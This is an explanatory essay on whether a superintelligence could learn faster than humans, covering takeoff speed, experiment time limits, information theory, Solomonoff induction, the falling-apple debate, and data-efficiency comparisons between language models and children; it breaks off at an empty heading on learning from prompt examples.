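# Whether a superintelligence would learn faster than humans, and what the task itself decides

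## What does it mean to learn faster than humans?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning in a 2014 book and distinguished three kinds, which Kaj Sotala summarises in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017). A speed superintelligence thinks faster than a person. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together outperform any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

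People who forecast such systems argue a good deal about takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In Bostrom's scheme, which the online summary *Superintelligence 6* sets out, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He models the process as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

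Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how poorly the system responds to that effort. Many forecasts of a fast takeoff also assume that a superintelligent system would learn new subjects far faster than people do. If that is wrong, or right only for some subjects, a system could be superhuman at mathematics and programming and still need years to get good at developing drugs.

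A superintelligence is defined as a system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Learning is a cognitive task, so a superintelligence would presumably be better at that too. But the definition doesn't specify how much better, or what "faster" measures.

### Three meanings of "faster"

Learning here means getting better, through observation, at predicting which actions will work. The idea goes back to a formal account of intelligence by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, on which Sotala builds. In their account, an agent acts in a series of steps, and at each step it picks an action and receives an observation and a reward. The agent is intelligent to the extent that it can collect high rewards across a very wide range of environments. Sotala takes this to mean that a more intelligent agent needs fewer observations to predict which of its actions will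 earn the most reward. Machine-learning researchers call this sample efficiency, which is how well a learner performs for a given number of observations or tries.

By that measure, today's AI is slow. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes current systems as needing much more data than a person to learn a new skill, though they think faster and run in far greater numbers. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It also played far more games in that day than a professional plays in a career, so it learned Go much faster than any human in terms of time, but much more slowly per game.

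Learning speed can be measured in calendar time, the time that passes in the outside world while the learner learns. The technology writer Kevin Kelly used the phrase in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, to point out that experiments on living things take days, months or years however fast the experimenter thinks. Calendar time is usually what matters for questions about takeoff, because governments and competitors react in calendar time too.

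"Faster" can also mean using less computation. Muehlhauser (2012) compares two agents that are equally good at getting what they prefer, but one needs far more computing time and resources. The more efficient agent seems more intelligent, so he adopts Yudkowsky's description of intelligence as optimization power divided by resources used. A learner that needs less computation costs less to run, but it finishes sooner only if computation was limiting its speed. The measures can also conflict, because learning more from each observation may well take more computation per observation.

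"The learner" can also mean either a trained network or the algorithm that trained it. A neural network trained on chess does badly at Go, but the same algorithm can master Go from a fresh start. Forethought puts a lot of weight on this difference and draws a parallel with humans, whose way of learning evolved for hunting on the savanna but turned out to work for string theory. Someone who calls AI a poor learner could mean that a finished network adapts badly to new situations, or that the training algorithm needs too many examples, and fixing one problem need not fix the other. Comparisons with people also have to allow for prior knowledge, which is what a learner knows or assumes before seeing the new evidence. An experienced cook who masters a new dish in one attempt has drawn on thousands of earlier meals, so counting only that attempt understates the experience the skill required.

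### A time budget

A lot of learning about the world goes in rounds. Someone forms a guess, tests it and learns from the result. If the rounds have to follow one another, the time they take is

calendar time = number of rounds × (thinking time + testing time)

Suppose a human team needs 100 rounds to solve an engineering problem, and each round takes 6 days of thinking and 1 day of testing. The team finishes in 700 days. A system that thinks 1,000 times faster but is otherwise no better would make the same 100 guesses and run the same 100 tests. Its thinking would take under nine minutes a round, but each test would still take a day. The whole project would take about 101 days, so the system would finish only about seven times faster than the team. A system that thought a million times faster than the team would save only about another 14 hours.

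Suppose next that the system also learns more from each test and needs only 10 rounds. It finishes in about 10 days, a 70-fold speedup. Cutting the rounds to 10 would shorten the project to 70 days even at human thinking speed. Each round avoided also saves a day of testing, so sample efficiency can matter more than raw speed once thinking is no longer the slow part.

The ceiling of seven is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a program gains from extra processors. In a chapter of Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Sotala carries the rule over to groups of researchers. If a fraction f of a group's performance depends on one capability, and that capability improves by a factor of n, then the overall improvement goes as

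1 / [(1 − f) + f/n]

In the example, thinking takes up six days out of seven, so f is 6/7. With n at 1,000, the formula gives a speedup of 6.96, and however large n grows, the speedup never passes 7. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives an everyday version. A shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast.

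A faster thinker's gain therefore depends heavily on how long the tests take. In the table, only the length of a test changes, while the 100 rounds and the 6 days of human thinking stay the same.

| Length of one test | Human team | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster, only 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 600 days | 16 hours (gain of about 900) | 1.6 hours (gain of about 9,000) |
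| 1 day | 700 days | 101 days (gain of 7) | 10 days (gain of 70) |
| 30 days | 3,600 days | 3,001 days (gain of 1.2) | 300 days (gain of 12) |

A programmer running a short piece of code faces roughly a one-minute test, while a biologist waiting on an animal study faces something closer to a thirty-day test. The learner is identical in every row, but the same increase in thinking speed makes learning 900 times faster in one line of work and almost no faster in another.

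The budget is crude. Real teams think about the next step while the current test is still running, and independent tests can run in parallel and count as one round. *If Anyone Builds It* lists several ways in which more thought can also reduce waiting: noticing that old data already contain the answer, finding a quicker test that is just as reliable, or replacing a slow, reliable test with many fast, rough ones run at once. All of these fit the formula as fewer rounds or shorter tests, but they mean that its terms are not independent, since a better thinker may also change the testing time. Much of the disagreement is about how far it can do so.

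### What depends on the task

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns to ask how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what timescale. An air force with no spare planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for its cultures to grow may likewise gain little from more intelligence.

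How fast a superintelligence could learn depends in good part on physics, which determines how long many tests take and how noisy their results are. Amodei mentions procedures with bacteria or other cells that run for days or weeks, animal experiments that run for months, and human studies that run for years. He adds that many experiments have to come in sequence because each builds on the last, so a project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce. As for noise, if errors are independent, the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so halving it takes four times as many. A cleverer experimenter can look for a better instrument, but with the same instrument would need just as many measurements as anyone else. Amodei expects some of these limits to soften over time, for example if AI works out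 how to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals.

Psychology comes in twice, and the two are easy to confuse.

Psychologists have studied which tasks people can become expert at through practice. Practice needs feedback, because people repeat the same mistakes without some sign of how well they are doing. Sotala notes that in some professions, experienced practitioners do little better than novices because the work gives them too little feedback. A task also needs validity, which is how reliably observable cues in a field go with outcomes. The 2016 preprint of Sotala's paper takes this idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who consider validity fairly high in firefighting and almost absent in long-range political forecasting. These findings come from human learners, but validity is mostly a fact about the field, so it should constrain machines too,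 though it may constrain them less. A machine might pick up on cues that no person has noticed, so a field that looks close to random to human experts could turn out to be partly predictable.

Human psychology can also be the thing to be learned. A system that negotiates, sells or deceives has to predict what particular people will do. How fast it can learn to do this depends partly on how regular their behaviour is and how long they take to respond. Amodei says that anything involving communication with people can move only so fast.

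Sotala retells an example from Klein in which a fire lieutenant was fighting what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. He felt that something was off and ordered his crew out, just before the floor collapsed into a burning basement. How he had learned to read fires so well is a question about expertise, and it is separate from whether an outsider could have predicted his order.

### The dispute so far

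In May 2008 Yudkowsky published *That Alien Message*, a story meant to show that a superintelligence could learn far more than people do from far less evidence. The learners in it also think enormously faster, living through half a billion years in what is three days for the slow aliens. That September Kelly argued nearly the opposite, that thinking cannot replace experiment. Late in the same year Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. Hanson held that most of what makes a mind capable is accumulated knowledge and routines, which grow in small steps. Yudkowsky answered that there might be master tricks for acquiring such content faster, as the scientific method once was. Kelly (2017) restated his position, saying that intelligence is only one factor in progress. In a paper that year, Sotala separated two questions that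 earlier arguments had tended to run together, how much more capable than humans AI could become and how easily, in time and resources, it could get there. He concluded that a quick rise could not be ruled out. The argument has since moved to training data, and in September 2026 Forethought argued that a shortage of it would slow an explosion in AI abilities without stopping it. In terms of the time budget, Yudkowsky's case is largely about the number of rounds and Kelly's is about testing time. They could both be right about the same task, because a learner that needs 10 rounds where people need 100 still has to wait for 10 tests.

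## How much can be learned from a given amount of evidence?

A learner that needs 10 rounds where people need 100 has to get more out of each observation, and probability theory limits how much anyone can get. The starting point is Bayes' rule, which gives the odds someone should put on a hypothesis after seeing new evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of it if the hypothesis is false)

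Suppose the odds that a patient has a disease are 1 to 99, and a test comes out positive for 90% of people who have it and 10% of people who don't. A positive result multiplies the odds by nine, to 9 to 99, which is a probability of about 8%. If the errors of the two tests are independent, a second positive result raises the odds to 81 to 99, a probability of 45%.

### Counting in bits

Suppose someone has picked one of a million equally likely numbers and will truthfully answer yes/no questions about it. The best question rules out half of the remaining numbers whether the answer is yes or no. Nineteen answers can distinguish only 524,288 possibilities and twenty can distinguish 1,048,576, so it takes 20 questions to be sure of finding the number. An answer that halves the possibilities provides one bit of information, and no yes/no question yields more than that on average. Asking "Is it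 7?" would identify the number immediately if the answer were yes, but the answer is almost always no, so the question yields about 0.00002 bits on average.

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky likewise says that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. The word "expected" matters because a surprising answer can eliminate far more than half. His later essay on the MIRI website omits the word, which makes the limit sound stricter than it is.

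A learner who eliminates only a quarter of the remaining numbers with each answer needs 49 answers instead of 20, so a perfect reasoner would learn only about two and a half times as fast. A learner who eliminates 1% at a time needs about 1,375. A superintelligence could therefore be enormously more sample-efficient than people only where they waste nearly everything they observe. Prior knowledge also reduces the number of answers needed. A learner who already knows that the number is one of a particular thousand needs only 10, and that saving comes from what it knows, not from better reasoning.

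### The cost of noise

Real answers are sometimes wrong. If each one has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, it carries at most

1 − [0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9)] ≈ 0.53 bits

The term in brackets is the uncertainty about whether a given answer is wrong. Reliably singling out one number in a million now takes at least about 38 answers, however good the questioner. Someone who asked each of the 20 halving questions five times and went with the majority would use 100 answers and still get the wrong number about one time in six. A better questioner could get much closer to 38.

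Noise also makes small effects expensive to detect. Suppose a treatment shifts some measurement by a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals differ. For the height of adult men, that would be about 7 millimetres. Researchers who compare a treated group with an untreated one commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, and want an 80% chance of noticing a real one. They then need, in each group, about

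2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,600 people

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For an effect half that size they need about 6,300.

A superintelligence with only the same measurements would do hardly any better than a competent statistician, because for well-behaved data the standard test already uses nearly all the information about the difference. It could do better if it knew more about the people. If it could predict three-quarters of the variance between them from their medical records, it would need only about 400 people per group. However intelligent it was, it could do this only if the records contained such predictors.

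### An ideal learner

Scientists don't start with a list of a million hypotheses. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out what an ideal learner might do without one. His method, Solomonoff induction, predicts the next symbol in a sequence as follows:

1. Take every possible program for some fixed computer, and treat each one as a hypothesis about what is producing the data.
2. Give each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so that short programs count for most.
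3. Discard the programs whose output contradicts the data so far.
4. Predict the next symbol by adding up the weights of the programs that remain.

The second step is a version of Occam's razor, the rule to prefer simpler explanations. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data, usually written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces the data.

If a program K bits long produces the data, the method makes at most K mistakes, even if the sequence never ends. A mistake here means giving the correct next bit a probability of one half or less. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, while the true program, which started with a weight of 2^−K, always remains. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a sharper bound, in which the probabilities that the method puts on wrong symbols add up to at most K × ln 2 over the whole sequence, or about 693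 for a 1,000-bit program. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) states that when the data involve chance, the expected total of the squared errors is finite, with a limit that depends on the complexity of the true probabilities.

This guarantee is less helpful for very short records. It limits how many mistakes the learner makes but not when it makes them, so a learner that has seen only three video frames may not have made most of them yet. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* accordingly presents the result as a justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity. The value of K also depends on the choice of computer. Switching computers changes K by at most a constant, but a constant of a few thousand bits could decide which hypothesis looks best after a small amount of data.

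The guarantee also gets weaker when only part of the data follows a rule. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) considers sequences such as 00 11 00 00 11, where every second bit repeats the one before it and the others can be anything. Earlier work had shown that the method's errors on the predictable bits shrink towards zero, but this paper shows that for some patterns the sum of these errors still grows without limit. The sum of their squares is bounded, but the bound can grow exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern.

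No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. Some programs run forever without producing the next symbol, and no general procedure can identify all of them, so nobody can finish adding up the weights. Any other method with Solomonoff's guarantee must also be uncomputable. For any predictor that a computer can run, a simple program can generate a sequence by always choosing the bit that the predictor considers less likely, and the predictor will get every bit wrong.

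A real learner can at best approximate the ideal, Solomonoff induction. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that a predictor can be arbitrarily close to the ideal on average and still make errors that grow exponentially with the complexity of its environment. The proof changes the ideal's predictions only after histories to which the ideal assigns extremely low probability. One environment is certain to produce those histories, so the altered predictor keeps making errors there. This is a constructed worst case, and it doesn't show that ordinary learners fail in this way. But it does show that closeness to Solomonoff induction on average doesn't guarantee that a system will do well in a particular world.

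### Learners with limited computation

How much a learner can get out of data depends on how much it can compute. A standard example is the pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a secret seed of, say, 256 bits into a billion bits that look random. A reasoner with unlimited computation could try all the seeds, find the right one and predict everything that follows. If the generator is secure, as cryptographers believe good ones are, no feasible computation can predict the next bit noticeably better than a coin toss. The unlimited reasoner could therefore reduce the string to a short program and a 256-bit seed, while a reasoner limited to feasible computation would find a billion bits of noise.

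Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turn this difference into a measure. They take all the programs that run within a time limit T and can assign probabilities to the data. Among these they look for the program P that minimises

length of P + expected number of bits needed to encode the data using P

The length of the winning program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with this time limit can extract. The second term, time-bounded entropy, is the amount of information that looks random to such a learner. Randomly generated access keys in a configuration file have almost no epiplexity, and neither do photographs with their pixels shuffled, although both take many bits to store. Pictures of animals have much more, because their parts depend on one another in ways that a model can learn.

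Finding the shortest program is not feasible, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. A network's loss measures how badly it predicts, and it falls as the network learns. Their simpler estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. For a more rigorous estimate, they train a student network on data generated by a teacher network and add up how far the two networks' predictions differ during training. Both estimates are upper bounds on the theoretical quantity or stand-ins for it. A high value doesn't guarantee that what a network learned will help with any particular task.

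The theory explains how a learner can gain something by thinking about data it already has. AlphaZero was given only the rules of Go and a learning algorithm, and it ended up with a large network full of knowledge about the game. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could deduce all of that knowledge from the rules, but a limited one has to work it out. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, is a similar case. An observer with unlimited computing power could run the rules, but one with less does better to learn about the moving shapes that appear on the grid and how they collide, so it may learn more concepts than the rules contain.

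More computation lets a learner get more from the same evidence, sometimes much more, depending on the structure of the problem. With a computer a million times faster, someone guessing encryption keys by brute force can crack keys only about 20 bits longer in the same time, since each extra bit doubles the work.

Two puzzles on LessWrong, a discussion forum, illustrate the effect on a small scale. In 2022 a member posted a file of 2,095 numbers produced by a short program. Readers had two weeks to find the program, and they reconstructed it exactly in two days. It helped that some of them recognised the file's standard number format, and that each number was a simple function of earlier ones. A member then posted *Challenge*, with a file from a program of similar length that took nearly ten minutes to run, and said it would be a shock if anyone solved it. By May 2024 nobody had posted a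 solution there. Solomonoff's guarantee is about equally good for both files, because the programs are about equally short. This is weak evidence, since readers may have been tired of puzzles by then, but it fits the theory that short programs can be very hard to find.

### The falling apple

In Yudkowsky's story, astronomers on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 see stars flicker, giving them one bit per second. After a month and a half they have about 4.2 million bits, which form a grid somewhat like a picture. From this grid they develop two leading theories, one of which treats it as a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. A second grid arrives ten years later, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour that theory over its rival. The third grid gives them information about acceleration.

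Yudkowsky then claims that in our own world, a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would come up with general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. Three is the smallest number of frames from which anyone can calculate an acceleration. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, which replaces Newton's force with the curvature of space and time. Yudkowsky allows that the superintelligence might still favour Newton's theory after three frames, and adds that it might guess relativity from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass.

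He accepts that there are limits but thinks they lie far above anything people do. One is the limit of one halving per bit. He also says that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. His essay on the MIRI website, first published in 2022, makes the same argument about AI in general, that systems much smarter than people could learn from less evidence and that the theoretical upper bounds on this "seem very high".

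A raw count of bits doesn't refute the claim about the apple. Three uncompressed frames from a basic webcam contain about 22 million bits, more than five of the story's grids combined. One defender on LessWrong guessed that a program for the known laws of physics might fit into a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits. The claim depends on whether the bits in the frames have anything to do with gravity.

In April 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique arguing that most of them don't. titotal grants that the first frames would reveal a great deal. If the apple turns slightly between frames, the points near its centre shift more than those at the edges, and patterns disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other. From this a very good reasoner could guess that the apple is a solid object in three dimensions. A few more frames would suggest that it falls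 with constant acceleration. After that the returns drop off quickly, because frame 21 contains almost nothing that the first 20 didn't. But constant acceleration is compatible with many explanations:

- The camera is on board a spaceship that is speeding up.
- The ground exerts the same constant pull on everything.
- Objects have some unseen property, like electric charge, that draws them to the ground.
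- Objects naturally speed up unless something stops them.

Newton's explanation is that masses attract each other. To fit this to the video, the observer has to suppose that something out of view is about 25 orders of magnitude more massive than the apple, with its centre millions of metres away. Two apples falling side by side would look like evidence against Newton, because they don't visibly move towards each other. The pull between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. In ten seconds the pull would move each apple by about a billionth of a metre. titotal's figure is some ten times smaller, apparently because titotal didn't divide by the apple's mass, but no webcam could detect either distance.

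General relativity would be even harder to infer from images of a falling apple, because it and Newton's theory predict the same pixels. The classic evidence for general relativity came from the orbit of Mercury, which departs from Newton's prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century, and from starlight that bends slightly as it passes the Sun.

### What the defenders reply

Some of this dispute is about what Yudkowsky meant. titotal reads him as claiming that the frames would make Newton's theory highly probable and Einstein's fairly probable, but he wrote only that relativity would be "under direct consideration". That claim is safe but weak, because Solomonoff induction gives some weight to every hypothesis that a program can express, so relativity would be under consideration before the first frame arrived. For a learner to act on a hypothesis, the evidence has to make it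 more probable than its rivals.

Another reply is that relativity may not be much more complicated than Newton's theory. Einstein's equations fit on one line for a reader who knows the geometry of curved spaces, and a superintelligence might find that geometry as natural as people find flat space. titotal answers that someone without Einstein's other evidence has no reason to assume curved spacetime, and that a single constant acceleration is simpler than either theory. Under Bayes' rule, seeing the frames cannot change the odds between two theories that predict the same frames. Solomonoff's weights make a theory that needs a program 100 bits longer about 10^30 times less likely at the start, and three frames of an apple would not change that. The defenders are therefore relying on an assumption about which laws are simple, which a learner would need to have before seeing the frames.

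Other defenders point out that a photograph contains more than the path of an apple. The shadows, the lens distortion and the coloured fringes at edges all depend on how light behaves, and studying light could lead an observer to electromagnetism and then to relativity. Physicists took roughly that route, but they had careful measurements of electricity, magnetism and the speed of light. A webcam reduces colour to three numbers per pixel, and titotal doubts that anyone could recover a spectrum from that. titotal also admits that the essay's two pictures, of an apple and of grass, were a trick. They were computer graphics, and the software behind them contained neither theory of gravity. An observer would also have to allow for the possibility that the images were simulated.

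Besides gravity, a hypothesis that predicts pixels has to describe a camera, a planet, an apple, and how the laws of physics lead to what the camera records. Critics on the forum argued that this would take many more bits than the laws themselves. A defender answered that about a megabyte might be enough, and that an ideal reasoner could probably manage with a gigabyte of video of an apple falling in a forest. That is a reasonable guess, but a gigabyte of video is far more data than three frames.

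### Where the knowledge comes from

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a 2023 essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has done AI research at Amazon and Google Brain, goes further. Its author thinks the apple example fails, but supposes for the sake of argument that the frames do contain enough information. The essay distinguishes between the most that anyone could infer from some data and what a real system could work out. Its main example of the gap is finding the shortest route through a list of cities. The map determines the answer, but checking every route through a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the age of the universe.

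The example is weaker than it looks, because specialised programs have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities by ruling out most routes without checking them. A commenter under the essay also pointed out that an approximate answer is often good enough. The general point is stronger. Going through every possible 1,000-bit program would mean checking about 10^301 candidates, so any real learner needs a method for reaching good hypotheses without trying most of the bad ones.

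According to *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a learner interprets new evidence using earlier learning or built-in assumptions, which researchers call inductive bias. An image-recognition network that scans a picture through a small sliding window already assumes that an object is the same wherever it appears, so it doesn't have to learn this from examples. The paper counts such assumptions as a kind of knowledge and concludes that a superintelligence that knows nothing at all is impossible. Yudkowsky's story fits this quite well. Its people have little data about the aliens' world, which they have never seen, but they have all of human mathematics, a lifetime of ordinary experience and ten years for a whole civilisation to study each grid.

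The commenters' best reply is that a good learner may need fairly little built-in knowledge. The human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, so whatever people inherit that makes them good learners must fit into roughly that space. The author found this surprising and conceded part of the point, but noted that a genome needs a living cell and a mother to turn it into a person. If the commenters are right, a fairly compact set of assumptions might let a machine learn from far fewer examples than today's systems need. Nobody has shown how to find such a set, and evolution took a very long time to produce one.

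Commenters also raised AlphaZero's quick mastery of Go and chess. The author replied that playing millions of games is the kind of heavy processing the essay describes. One commenter eventually reduced the essay's thesis to the claim that a learner needs either a lot of good data or a lot of computation, which is hard to dispute and compatible with machines that learn much faster than people. Another compared the limits on learning to the limits on multiplication, which exist but wouldn't help humanity win a multiplication contest against a home computer from 1981. A theoretical limit may therefore be no obstacle in practice. It's harder to say whether learning resembles multiplication in this way, because a multiplication problem contains everything needed for the answer, and three frames of an apple may not.

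As titotal notes, an actual superintelligence would be unlikely to start with only three frames. A commenter under the other essay estimated that the internet contains tens of thousands of years of video and audio. A system trained on this would already know Newton's and Einstein's theories, and could recognise an apple falling under gravity from one frame. Its knowledge would help less with a question nobody has studied, such as whether a new drug has a small effect. It could narrow the plausible answers and suggest what to measure, but if much of the variation between patients remained unexplained, it would still need data from hundreds of them.

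## How do current AI systems compare with people as learners?

Current AI systems get far less out of each example than probability theory allows, and by the simplest count they also get far less than people do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. A token is the unit in which a language model reads text, usually a word or part of one. The estimate is reasonable: 18 years with 16 waking hours a day come to about 105,000 hours, which at 2,000 words an hour makes 210 million words. Companies train frontier models, the most capable systems of the day, on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. That gives

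10 trillion ÷ 200 million = 50,000

100 trillion ÷ 200 million = 500,000

Patel calls the difference "close to a million fold". A model would need 200 trillion tokens for the difference to reach a million fold, so the phrase fits only the upper part of his range.

Patel finds similar gaps outside language. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars, even counting the teenager's 16 years of everyday physical experience. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a common training method makes a model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

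### What the ratio leaves out

People and current AI systems start from different places, take in different kinds of data and end up knowing different things, so dividing one's token count by the other's is not a like-for-like comparison.

People also see, hear and touch things. Patel puts a person's sensory data at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would cut the ratio to between 100 and 10,000. But it isn't clear how to count visual data in tokens. If the eyes deliver a million bits a second, they deliver about 4 × 10^14 bits in 105,000 waking hours. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most 17 bits, so this would be equivalent to at least 22 trillion tokens, and the gap would almost disappear. Most of those bits are redundant, though, because one moment looks much like the next.

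Patel responds that sensory data can't be what makes people good learners, because blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. That is doubtful, because fluent signing conveys language about as fast as speech. His first argument is better, but it only shows that people can do without any one sense, since a blind child still hears, touches and moves around.

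People also start with whatever evolution gave them. The 200 million tokens leave out evolution's trial and error, and counting it would shrink the ratio enormously. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the equivalent of a trained network. It takes up less than a gigabyte, compared with terabytes for frontier models. He suggests that evolution found a good way of learning, and that each child still has to learn the content. If so, evolution explains the gap but doesn't remove it. AI developers would only have to find such a method once, and could then use it for every model they trained.

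Human languages are also unusually easy for humans to learn. Children pass on the forms they manage to learn, so over many generations a language tends to lose the ones that children find hard. A machine has to learn a system that developed to suit human brains. The ratio therefore probably overstates how well people would do with material that no human mind has shaped, such as raw readings from a particle detector.

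A trained model contains far more knowledge than any one person. Its training text covers medicine, law, many programming languages and a large share of the world's written languages. Suppose it would take 1,000 specialists to match that range. Together they would have heard and read 200 billion tokens, much of it the same everyday talk, and the ratio of the model's training tokens to theirs would fall to between 50 and 500.

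| What counts as the human data | Amount in tokens | Ratio for a model given 10 trillion | Ratio for a model given 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words heard and read by one adult | 200 million | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| One adult's senses, low estimate | 10 billion | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| One adult's senses, higher estimate | 100 billion | 100 | 1,000 |
| Words heard and read by 1,000 specialists | 200 billion | 50 | 500 |
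| One adult's sight, at a million bits a second | about 22 trillion | about 0.5 | about 5 |

The ratio is a poor measurement because it can be anything from less than one to half a million. Patel makes a better argument by comparing how people and models learn an additional skill. A model that has already read much of the internet still seems to need examples from hundreds of experts for each new skill, while an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors. Companies pay billions of dollars a year for these examples. Neither evolution nor breadth explains this difference very well. Patel doesn't think it stops AI from being useful at common office tasks, since a developer can spread the cost of training over billions of uses.

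### Training on less data

Researchers have also compared the two kinds of learner more directly, by giving language models about as much text as a child hears. The main effort is the BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million words in one track and at most 100 million in another. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares winning entries and related models with people. It cites evidence that by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process grammar much as adults do.

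The usual test is BLiMP, 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The dogs in the yard bark" and "The dogs in the yard barks". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people score close to 90%. The best model in the comparison, GPT-BERT from the 2024 round, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. The 2025 winners did no better on this test.

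For ordinary grammar, the gap is far smaller than a factor of 50,000. A model trained on twice as many words as a five-year-old has heard scores within a few points of an adult, so the trillions of tokens must mostly be needed for other things. But the small models do badly on the constructions that linguists find most interesting, which children master despite rarely hearing them. On a 2026 benchmark of such cases, a model trained on 10 million words scored 65%. On the part about forming questions, models did barely better than chance, and going from 10 million to 50 million words didn't help, which suggests that something other than the amount of text is missing.

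The small models also have a bigger advantage over children than the word limits suggest. Many of them go through the same text up to ten times, so a model with 100 million words may read a billion, while a child hears each sentence once. Much of their text also isn't speech to children, though that hardly seems to matter. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. They conclude that language models and infants learn in different ways, and that consistently high scores still take "inhuman amounts of data".

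Bigger networks learn more from each token, so one might hope that size alone would close the gap. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections and, by Patel's rough estimate, a frontier model has about 5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The best-known formula for how size and data affect a language model comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022:

loss = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

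Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When a developer splits a computing budget optimally between N and D, the N term is about 0.82 times the D term. In an infinitely large model the N term would vanish, so the D term could grow by a factor of 1.82 with no change in the loss. The model would then need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel rounds this to ten and infers that people must be on a different curve.

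The formula describes only one way of training, and other ways can get more from the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, which is also Patel's figure for a human upbringing, and tested how good a model could get with unlimited computation. Repeating the text and enlarging the network helped at first, but then the models began to overfit, meaning that they memorised their training text and got worse at predicting other text.

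Two changes helped. The first was to strengthen weight decay, a standard technique that discourages memorising by pulling a network's parameters towards zero. The best setting was about 30 times the usual one, and with it larger networks kept improving, towards a projected loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large one. The second was to train several networks separately and average their predictions. Three networks of 300 million parameters each beat the projection for a single infinite one, and with better settings the projected loss for an unlimited number of them was 3.27. A loss of 3.43 is equivalent to choosing the next token from about 31 equally likely ones, and a loss of 3.27 reduces that to about 26.

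Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times more data to match the limit of all these improvements together. This figure extrapolates to infinitely many, infinitely large networks, but some of the gains are available now. They trained one small network to imitate a group of eight and kept 83% of the benefit. Their best group of networks also did 9% better on average than the best conventionally trained model on three sets of test questions. When they trained an existing model further on mathematical text, their approach did better with 4 billion tokens than the ordinary one did with 73 billion, a gain they put at 17.5 times.

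These gains are large for fairly simple changes, but small next to the ratio at the start. Multiplying 8.5 by 5.17 gives a combined gain of 44, which is generous because both numbers assume unlimited size. Dividing 50,000 by 44 still leaves a factor of more than 1,000. Loss is an awkward measure for this comparison, though, because people are worse than language models at guessing the next token of web text, however much data either has had.

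### Learning from examples in the prompt

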